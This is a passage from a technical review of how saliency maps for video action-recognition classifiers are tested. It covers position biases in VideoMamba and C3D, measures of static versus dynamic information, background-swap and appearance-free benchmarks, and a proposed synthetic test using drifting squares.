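*READ* does include such controls. It compares its method with a random map and a fixed map that favours the centre. It tests three rankings separately: whole frames, patches within each frame, and all patches in all frames together. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so the correct tennis map above would get 0.30 and the reversed one −0.30. The table gives the scores for the small version of VideoMamba. MambaLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for Mamba models.

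| Map | Frames, Something-Something V2 | Frames, Kinetics-400 | Frames, COIN | Patches, Something-Something V2 | Patches, Kinetics-400 | Patches, COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| LayerCAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
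| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

Without using the model or the video, the centre map scores 0.101 for patches on Something-Something V2, about half the score of Integrated Gradients. All the saliency methods beat both controls in every column, so they find something the classifier uses. READ is best at ranking frames on Kinetics-400 and COIN, and MambaLRP is best at everything else, including the combined ranking.

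READ also shows that processing order can distort a saliency map. VideoMamba's hidden state fades a little with each new patch. The classifier takes its answer from the end of the backward pass, which reaches the first frame last, so the first frame's contribution fades least. If 90% of a contribution survived each further frame, the first of 16 frames would keep all of its contribution and the last only 21%.

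The recurrence is linear once the input has fixed its coefficients, so READ can express the final state as an exact sum of each patch's contribution, reduced by its later decay. READ estimates how much each contribution supports the class, and when it scores whole frames, it partly divides out the advantage of position. On 300 Kinetics-400 clips, the first frame scored highest in 86.7% of clips for LayerCAM, 67.0% for MambaLRP and 28.0% for READ, compared with 6.2% expected by chance.

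Clips of pure noise serve as a control because no frame contains an event. For the model trained on Something-Something V2, MambaLRP's frame scores still fell over the clip, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and frame number. READ's correlation was 0.07, close to that of random maps. For the Kinetics-400 model, some bias toward earlier frames remained with both methods, with correlations of −0.29 for READ and −0.51 for MambaLRP.

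A map with more bias toward the first frame may still be the more faithful one. If the first frame's contribution really fades less, the classifier may depend on it more, and a faithful map should reflect that. On Something-Something V2, MambaLRP's scores peaked on the first frame in 35.7% of clips and READ's in 6.7%, but MambaLRP did better in the frame test.

*Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (Anders and others, 2018) found a different position effect in C3D. It computed deep Taylor maps for 1,000 sports videos and added up the relevance in each frame. The first and last frames of the 16-frame clips received roughly twice as much as the middle ones. In an untrained copy of C3D, the edges received less than the middle, because the middle frames have more connections to the output. So C3D acquired this "border effect" in training, whereas VideoMamba's first-frame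 effect comes from the order in which it processes the frames. A weight-randomisation check wouldn't expose the border effect, because randomising the weights removes it.

The paper explains the effect as compensation for clips that are too short. Spacing frames further apart, so that each clip covers more time, weakened the effect. Using every second frame also raised accuracy by about one percentage point without retraining. Later frames also tended to receive more relevance, but this tendency was weaker. It was strongest at the start of videos, where title screens are common.

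The border effect was strong even when the clip was one frame repeated 16 times, so neither motion nor differences in content between frames can explain the extra relevance at the edges. The Cardiff group's subtraction method found the most motion relevance in what were apparently the first and last frames of the pull-up clip. If frozen clips have a stronger border effect than ordinary ones, subtracting their maps should remove too much relevance at the edges. That would make the border effect a less likely explanation for the pull-up result, although the two studies trained C3D on different videos.

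### A perfect score without motion

When a map does well on these tests and clearly beats random and centre maps, the pixels or frames it ranks highest matter to the prediction. The tests don't show which properties of those pixels or frames matter.

For the highest-score classifier and the clip in which only one frame shows the ball, a map that puts all its relevance on the ball in that frame would get the best possible deletion score, because confidence drops at the first step. It would do just as well on insertion. A sweep that blanks or freezes whole frames would also identify that frame as the most important, even though this classifier can't use motion.

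A correct map can also score poorly on a deletion test when the classifier does rely on movement. If the classifier recognises pull-ups from a single rise and fall, and the clip contains four, removing the highest-ranked one leaves three, so confidence may hardly change.

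## Tests on videos where the answer is known

To test whether a saliency map correctly shows if a classifier used a racket's shape or its swing, we need a classifier whose reliance on motion or scene is already known from another source. Several existing measurements could provide this knowledge, but researchers have mostly used them to study classifiers rather than to check saliency maps.

### Shuffled and restyled pairs

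Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured what a network's channels respond to, a channel being the output of one learned pattern detector. They made two kinds of video pairs. In a static pair, both videos have the same frames, but one has them in shuffled order. In a dynamic pair, the movement is the same, but a program has given the two videos different colours and textures. For each channel $i$, they computed the correlation across many pairs between its average activation for the first video, $z_1$, and for the second, $z_2$:

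$$s_F^i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_1^F(i),\, z_2^F(i)\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(z_1^F(i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(z_2^F(i)\big)}}$$

Here $F$ is the kind of pair, static or dynamic. A channel is static if its correlation exceeds 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if it does so only for dynamic pairs, and joint if it does so for both. A channel that detects the green of a tennis court would respond similarly after shuffling but not after restyling, so it would be static.

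To describe a whole layer, they average the correlations over its channels and convert the averages $S$ into shares:

$$\text{share}_F = \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{1}}$$

The last term stands for pairs of identical videos, whose correlation is 1. (The published formula uses a sum instead of the average, but then identical videos wouldn't give 1.) If the correlations lie between 0 and 1, this conversion keeps every share between 15.5% and 42.2%, so a dynamic share of 21% is near the bottom of the range.

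The table gives the shares Kowal and colleagues found in the last layer of two networks, with the correlation each share implies in brackets. SlowOnly receives 8 widely spaced frames and FastOnly receives 32 closely spaced ones.

| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% (0.95) | 21.4% (0.37) | 30.9% (0.70) | 27.3% (0.57) |
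| Diving48 | 34.0% (0.77) | 23.1% (0.38) | 27.3% (0.42) | 23.8% (0.28) |
| Something-Something V2 | 32.6% (0.70) | 23.6% (0.38) | 23.0% (0.25) | 28.5% (0.47) |

FastOnly trained on Something-Something V2 is the only model that leans towards dynamic information. SlowOnly's dynamic correlation is almost the same for all three datasets. Training on Something-Something V2 made SlowOnly more sensitive to shuffling, but no less sensitive to a change of style.

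The Diving48 result was surprising because the dataset's creators meant it to be one in which static information would not help much. Its classes are 48 dives that can differ by a single flip or rotation. As a check, Kowal and colleagues trained networks on shuffled frames, and these kept much of their normal accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 but lost more on Something-Something V2. Their conclusion that Diving48 depends less on dynamic information than people believed seems right, as long as "static" includes a collection of poses from several frames. Those poses could reveal a twist in any order, and they are separate from scene context such as the swimming pool.

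The measure probably overstates how much motion the networks encode. C2D's kernels each cover one frame, and it combines frames only by pooling, yet it had about as many dynamic channels as I3D and SlowOnly. Kowal and colleagues take this as a sign that the 3D networks had learned little about dynamics. But C2D's dynamic channels may well respond to shape, which largely survives restyling, and the same could be true of many dynamic channels in the other networks.

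A channel can also encode motion without affecting the prediction much. Dynamic channels did matter in a SlowFast network trained on Something-Something V2, where removing 70% of them lowered performance by 5% more than removing the same share of static channels. But Kowal and colleagues also trained networks while repeatedly switching off static channels. On the same dataset, dynamic channels rose from 10.7% to 80.0% of all static and dynamic channels, while accuracy barely changed (54.18% against 54.01%). Measuring how predictions change when the video changes is therefore a safer way to grade a saliency map.

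### People against the wrong background

The HAT benchmark is made by cutting people out of their videos and pasting them into others. Zhou and colleagues used these swapped clips to find that Slow-Only was biased towards the background. According to *DEVIAS* (2023), the set for Kinetics-400 has 5,631 videos. The table gives the share of clips for which each model predicted the person's action and the share for which it predicted the background's.

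| Model | Possible answers | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71% | 26.24% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32% | 15.07% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.06% | 20.01% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81% | 55.41% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25% | 53.66% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46% | 58.91% |
| InternVL3, 8B | 5 | 40.29% | 48.84% |
| InternVL3, 78B | 5 | 45.73% | 48.39% |

CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images with text, received only the middle frame of each clip. They had no motion to use, so their results show a preference for the scene over the person's posture and clothes. When Zhou and colleagues gave more frames to InternVL3, which can take several, it chose the person's action more often and the background's less often. A larger model also chose the person's action more often, but its background errors persisted.

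The averages don't show how widely the results varied between backgrounds. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89.09% of the clips with a background from that class, but it never predicted "dancing ballet" because of a ballet background. A weather map is specific to one action, whereas ballet can take place in many kinds of room.

Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, ran similar tests on TimeSformer. Its accuracy on UCF-101 was 91.8%. It kept 69.2% of that accuracy when the people were painted out, but only 28.9% when the background was replaced by a single colour. With the background alone, it kept 79.4% of its accuracy on 13 classes that people find hard to recognise without seeing several frames, and 65.8% on 13 classes that people can recognise from shuffled frames. This is the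 reverse of what one would expect.

Their background error isn't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' because it is a percentage of only the clips that the model got wrong. TimeSformer identified the person's action in 19.6% of swapped UCF-101 clips. It chose the background's action in 32.7% of the rest, which is 26.3% of all swapped clips.

Training can reduce this reliance on the background. Kobayashi and colleagues trained TimeSformer alongside a second network that received only shuffled or frozen clips, and pushed the two networks' features to be statistically independent. In one version, the background error fell from 32.7% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell by only half a point.

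Pasting can cause errors of its own, because the cut-out may have rough edges or omit the tennis player's racket. *DEVIAS* describes a version of HAT that would control for this by taking the new background from another video of the same action. If a model also fails on those clips, the mismatch between person and scene isn't the cause. Zhou and colleagues used only random backgrounds. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) reports that people could still recognise the actions in SCUBA, which Lee and colleagues used to test DANCE. However, participants only had to judge whether the moving parts showed a named action, which is easier than naming the action unaided.

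### Rendered scenes

Rendering avoids rough edges and keeps the movement exactly the same. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) applied motion-capture recordings of 20 actions to computer-generated people and rendered them from two distances in front of three backgrounds. They tested five models trained on Kinetics-400.

The background had little effect on how the models classified jogging and cartwheels, but a large effect for golf and celebrating. When the background was an autumn park, the models tended to predict one of a few actions, including golf, whatever the person was doing. Changing only the person's skin tone also changed some predictions. TC-CLIP, the most accurate model on these clips, had the predictions that changed most often. After correction for multiple comparisons, almost no pair of skin tones stood out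 from the others.

These results show that appearance matters even when the movement is fixed, but they can't show how much the movement matters. A model that predicted "golf" for every clip in the park would give the same output for every skin tone. Two of the five models, X3D and Slow, performed close to random on the rendered clips, so the skin-tone test excluded them.

### Movement without appearance

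Ilic and Pock made their appearance-free videos by shifting the pixels of a random coloured noise frame according to the optical flow of a real UCF-101 video. A network that identified 65.6% of actions from single ordinary frames identified 1.1% from single noise frames, about the same as guessing. Raw flow fields wouldn't have been good enough, because even one shows the outline of the moving body. Accuracy from single flow fields was 29.4%.

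Eleven architectures trained on these noise videos learned a fair amount. X3D reached 58.2% on the 101 classes, and the transformer MViT reached 39.8%. C2D, whose kernels don't compare frames, reached 42.6%, almost as much as I3D's 43.3%, possibly because the noise changes only where something moves, so pooling several frames could reveal the body's outline.

These figures show what an architecture can learn, but they don't show what a classifier trained on ordinary footage uses. In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) therefore trained people and models on ordinary clips of five actions, then tested them on noise without further training. Chance accuracy was 20%. They also made a version with sparse moving dots, in which extra dots flicker in the background and obscure the body's outline.

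| | Ordinary clips | Moving noise | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| TimeSformer | 93.9% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| MViTv2 | 100% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| DINOv3, averaged over frames | 80.7% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| Two-stream model | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| Two-stream model without its gate | 96.4% | 60.7% | 33.5% |

DINOv3 is an image model, and averaging its features over frames discards their order. It still scored 80.7% on the ordinary clips, so static information is very useful even for recognizing actions such as lunges and push-ups. TimeSformer did no better than DINOv3 on noise.

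TimeSformer's low scores may reflect the unfamiliar input, so they don't establish that it ignores motion. The last two rows show that a model can score poorly even when it receives optical flow as a separate input, as both versions of the two-stream model do. The gate weakens the flow wherever neighbouring directions disagree, which suppresses the flickering dots. Without the gate, accuracy on the dots dropped from 64.3% to 33.5%.

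### Do classifiers rely mainly on context?

For datasets like UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, the independent tests support the direction of the Cardiff group's estimate that about 90% of C3D's relevance was contextual, but not the number itself. They don't support the claim for every dataset.

*Keeping Your Eye on the Ball* (2021) compared a transformer that received one random frame with one that received eight frames. On Kinetics-400, accuracy was 73.2% with one frame and 79.7% with eight. On Something-Something V2, it was 27.1% with one frame and 66.5% with eight. The one-frame model thus reached 92% of the eight-frame accuracy on the first dataset and 41% on the second. A single frame shows posture as well as setting, so the 92% doesn't measure the contribution of scene context alone.

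This pattern was already known in 2018, when Stroud, Ross and colleagues cited earlier work in *D3D* in which playing Kinetics clips backwards hardly affected the accuracy of 3D networks. They also tried to predict optical flow from a 3D network's features. Features learned for action recognition did worse than features trained to predict flow, so the network could have represented motion better than it did.

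Evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is limited. Most of the classifiers tested by Kumar and Giese (2026) and by Băltărețu and colleagues (2026) date from 2021 or earlier. InternVL3, from 2025, was still biased towards the background. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that such models routinely describe reversed clips, such as one of a candle rebuilding itself, as if they were running forwards. The bias has therefore lasted into newer kinds of model, but none of these studies measures how much of a recent model's evidence comes from the scene.

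There may be no single figure for how much a video-language model relies on the scene rather than the person. Zhou and colleagues reduced GPT-4o mini's background errors by 4.75% by telling it to consider only the person, and by up to 9.85% with automatically written instructions. If this reliance shifts with the wording of the question, a saliency map explains only the model's response to one question about one clip.

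### Planting the cue

Measurements on natural classifiers are averages over many clips, but a saliency map explains a single clip. It would be better to train classifiers so that we know what evidence they use for every clip.

Yang and Kim (2019) built such a test for photographs, called BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects from 10 classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from 10 classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, both on the same 100,000 images. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance and left the scene network's accuracy intact. Removing the scenes had the opposite effect.

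A good saliency method should therefore give the dog more relevance in the object network than in the scene network. BAM's model contrast score measures the difference:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Here $G$ is the average relevance of the object's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, over images that the network classified correctly. A useless method that gives every pixel zero relevance would look excellent on the scene network alone, but comparing the two networks gives it a contrast of 0. Yang and Kim tested seven explanation methods with this score and two other scores, and the ranking of the methods depended on which score they used.

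A video counterpart that grades saliency maps on motion and scene is hard to find, although some studies include parts of one. Hwang and colleagues trained a network on artificial clips in which only the direction of movement was informative, but they did this to study shuffling, not to grade saliency maps. Solopova and colleagues explained a deepfake classifier that received only optical flow, but they compared the explanations with people's opinions rather than with a known answer.

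A simple test could use clips of a square drifting left or right across a plain background. The background is blue or green and the square is white or yellow, in every combination. Each clip also appears in reverse with the opposite direction as its label, so a network that ignores the order of frames can't get more than 50% of the directions right. One network learns to predict the direction and another the background colour.

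The next step is to confirm which cue each network uses by changing one cue at a time. Suppose reversing the clips changes 97% of the direction network's answers and 1% of the background network's, while recolouring the background changes 2% and 98%, respectively. We would then know, without using a saliency map, that the two networks rely on different evidence.

The test would be too easy with only these two networks. The direction is visible on the square and the background colour is visible around it, so an ordinary saliency map could tell the networks apart by position. Adding a third network that names the square's colour, much like the classifier that only looks for red balls, would make the test harder.

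In a worked example, a square 3 pixels wide moves one pixel per frame along a strip of 12 pixels. Each network's relevance adds up to 18 per frame, with 6 on each pixel of the square for the direction and square-colour networks, and 2 on each of the 9 background pixels for the background network. We assume that the two colour networks average their scores over frames, and that a frozen clip gives the direction network no evidence. The table gives the share of relevance that each method would attribute to motion, with a filter threshold low enough for every rise to pass.

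| Method | Direction network | Background network | Square-colour network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Relevance on the moving square | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter for rising relevance | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| Subtraction of frozen maps | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As with the red ball, the filter keeps one of the square's three pixels. On the background network's map, it keeps the one pixel that the square has just uncovered.

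The fairest way to score each method is to compare its maps for two networks on the same clip and count how often the direction network gets the higher share, with ties counting as half. This avoids comparing scales across methods. All three methods would score 100% when the other network is the background one. Against the square-colour network, the first two would score 50%, the same as guessing. A better threshold would not help the filter here, because it starts from the ordinary map, which is identical for the two networks.

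Real networks would give messier results. A direction network that has never been trained on still clips might lean towards "right" when given one. If the frozen map contained 9 units of relevance for that answer, subtraction would attribute only 50% to motion. One could repeat the experiment with separately labelled still clips in the training data. If subtraction then did better, the improvement would show how much unfamiliar input had harmed it.

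The same clips could show whether the two masks of Vasu and colleagues do better than an ordinary map. Their motion mask should keep at least two frames for the direction network, while one is enough for either colour network. But the method adds an optical-flow term for networks with a single output, and all three networks have one. The square moves at a constant speed, so every frame has the same flow, and a mask that keeps $n$ of 8 frames has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{n/8}$ with the flow, which is 0.35 for one frame and 1 for all eight. The term would therefore push the motion masks for all three networks towards keeping every frame, and the difference between the networks could disappear.

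### Would the results carry over?

A method that does well on drifting squares might still fail on tennis. A network trained on squares can rely on a single cue, while a classifier of real actions combines the swing with the player's posture, the racket and the court. Freezing also removes motion more cleanly from a video of a square, because every frame shows the same object and nothing else is lost. This is a large part of why subtraction gets a perfect score in the table.

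Success on clips of moving squares is therefore only weak evidence that a method works, but failure tells us more. A method that can't distinguish direction from colour when there is one object on a plain background probably won't manage with a player, a ball and a crowd. The failure could still be caused by the clips themselves. Nothing changes from frame to frame inside a plain square, so all the visible movement is at its edges. A textured square would be a fairer test.

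Training data can also be designed to make a network rely on a mix of cues. BAM does this by adding a dog to every image in a chosen number of its ten scene classes, from one to all ten. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten classes, removing it reduced accuracy only from 95% to 93%. In the video version, direction could match the label in every training clip, while background colour matched it in 60%, 80% or 100% of clips. Reversing and recolouring the clips would show how much each network relies on direction, and a good method should rank the networks in the same order by motion share.

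Rendered people would bring the test closer to real footage. One network could learn to tell sitting down from standing up, with each clip of one action being a clip of the other played backwards. A second network could learn to tell a park from a plaza in the same clips. X3D and Slow performed poorly on rendered clips, but that wouldn't be an obstacle here because the two new networks would train on such clips from the start. Băltărețu and colleagues needed five to six hours to render 1,400 videos, so 10,000 would take about 36 to 43 hours at that rate.
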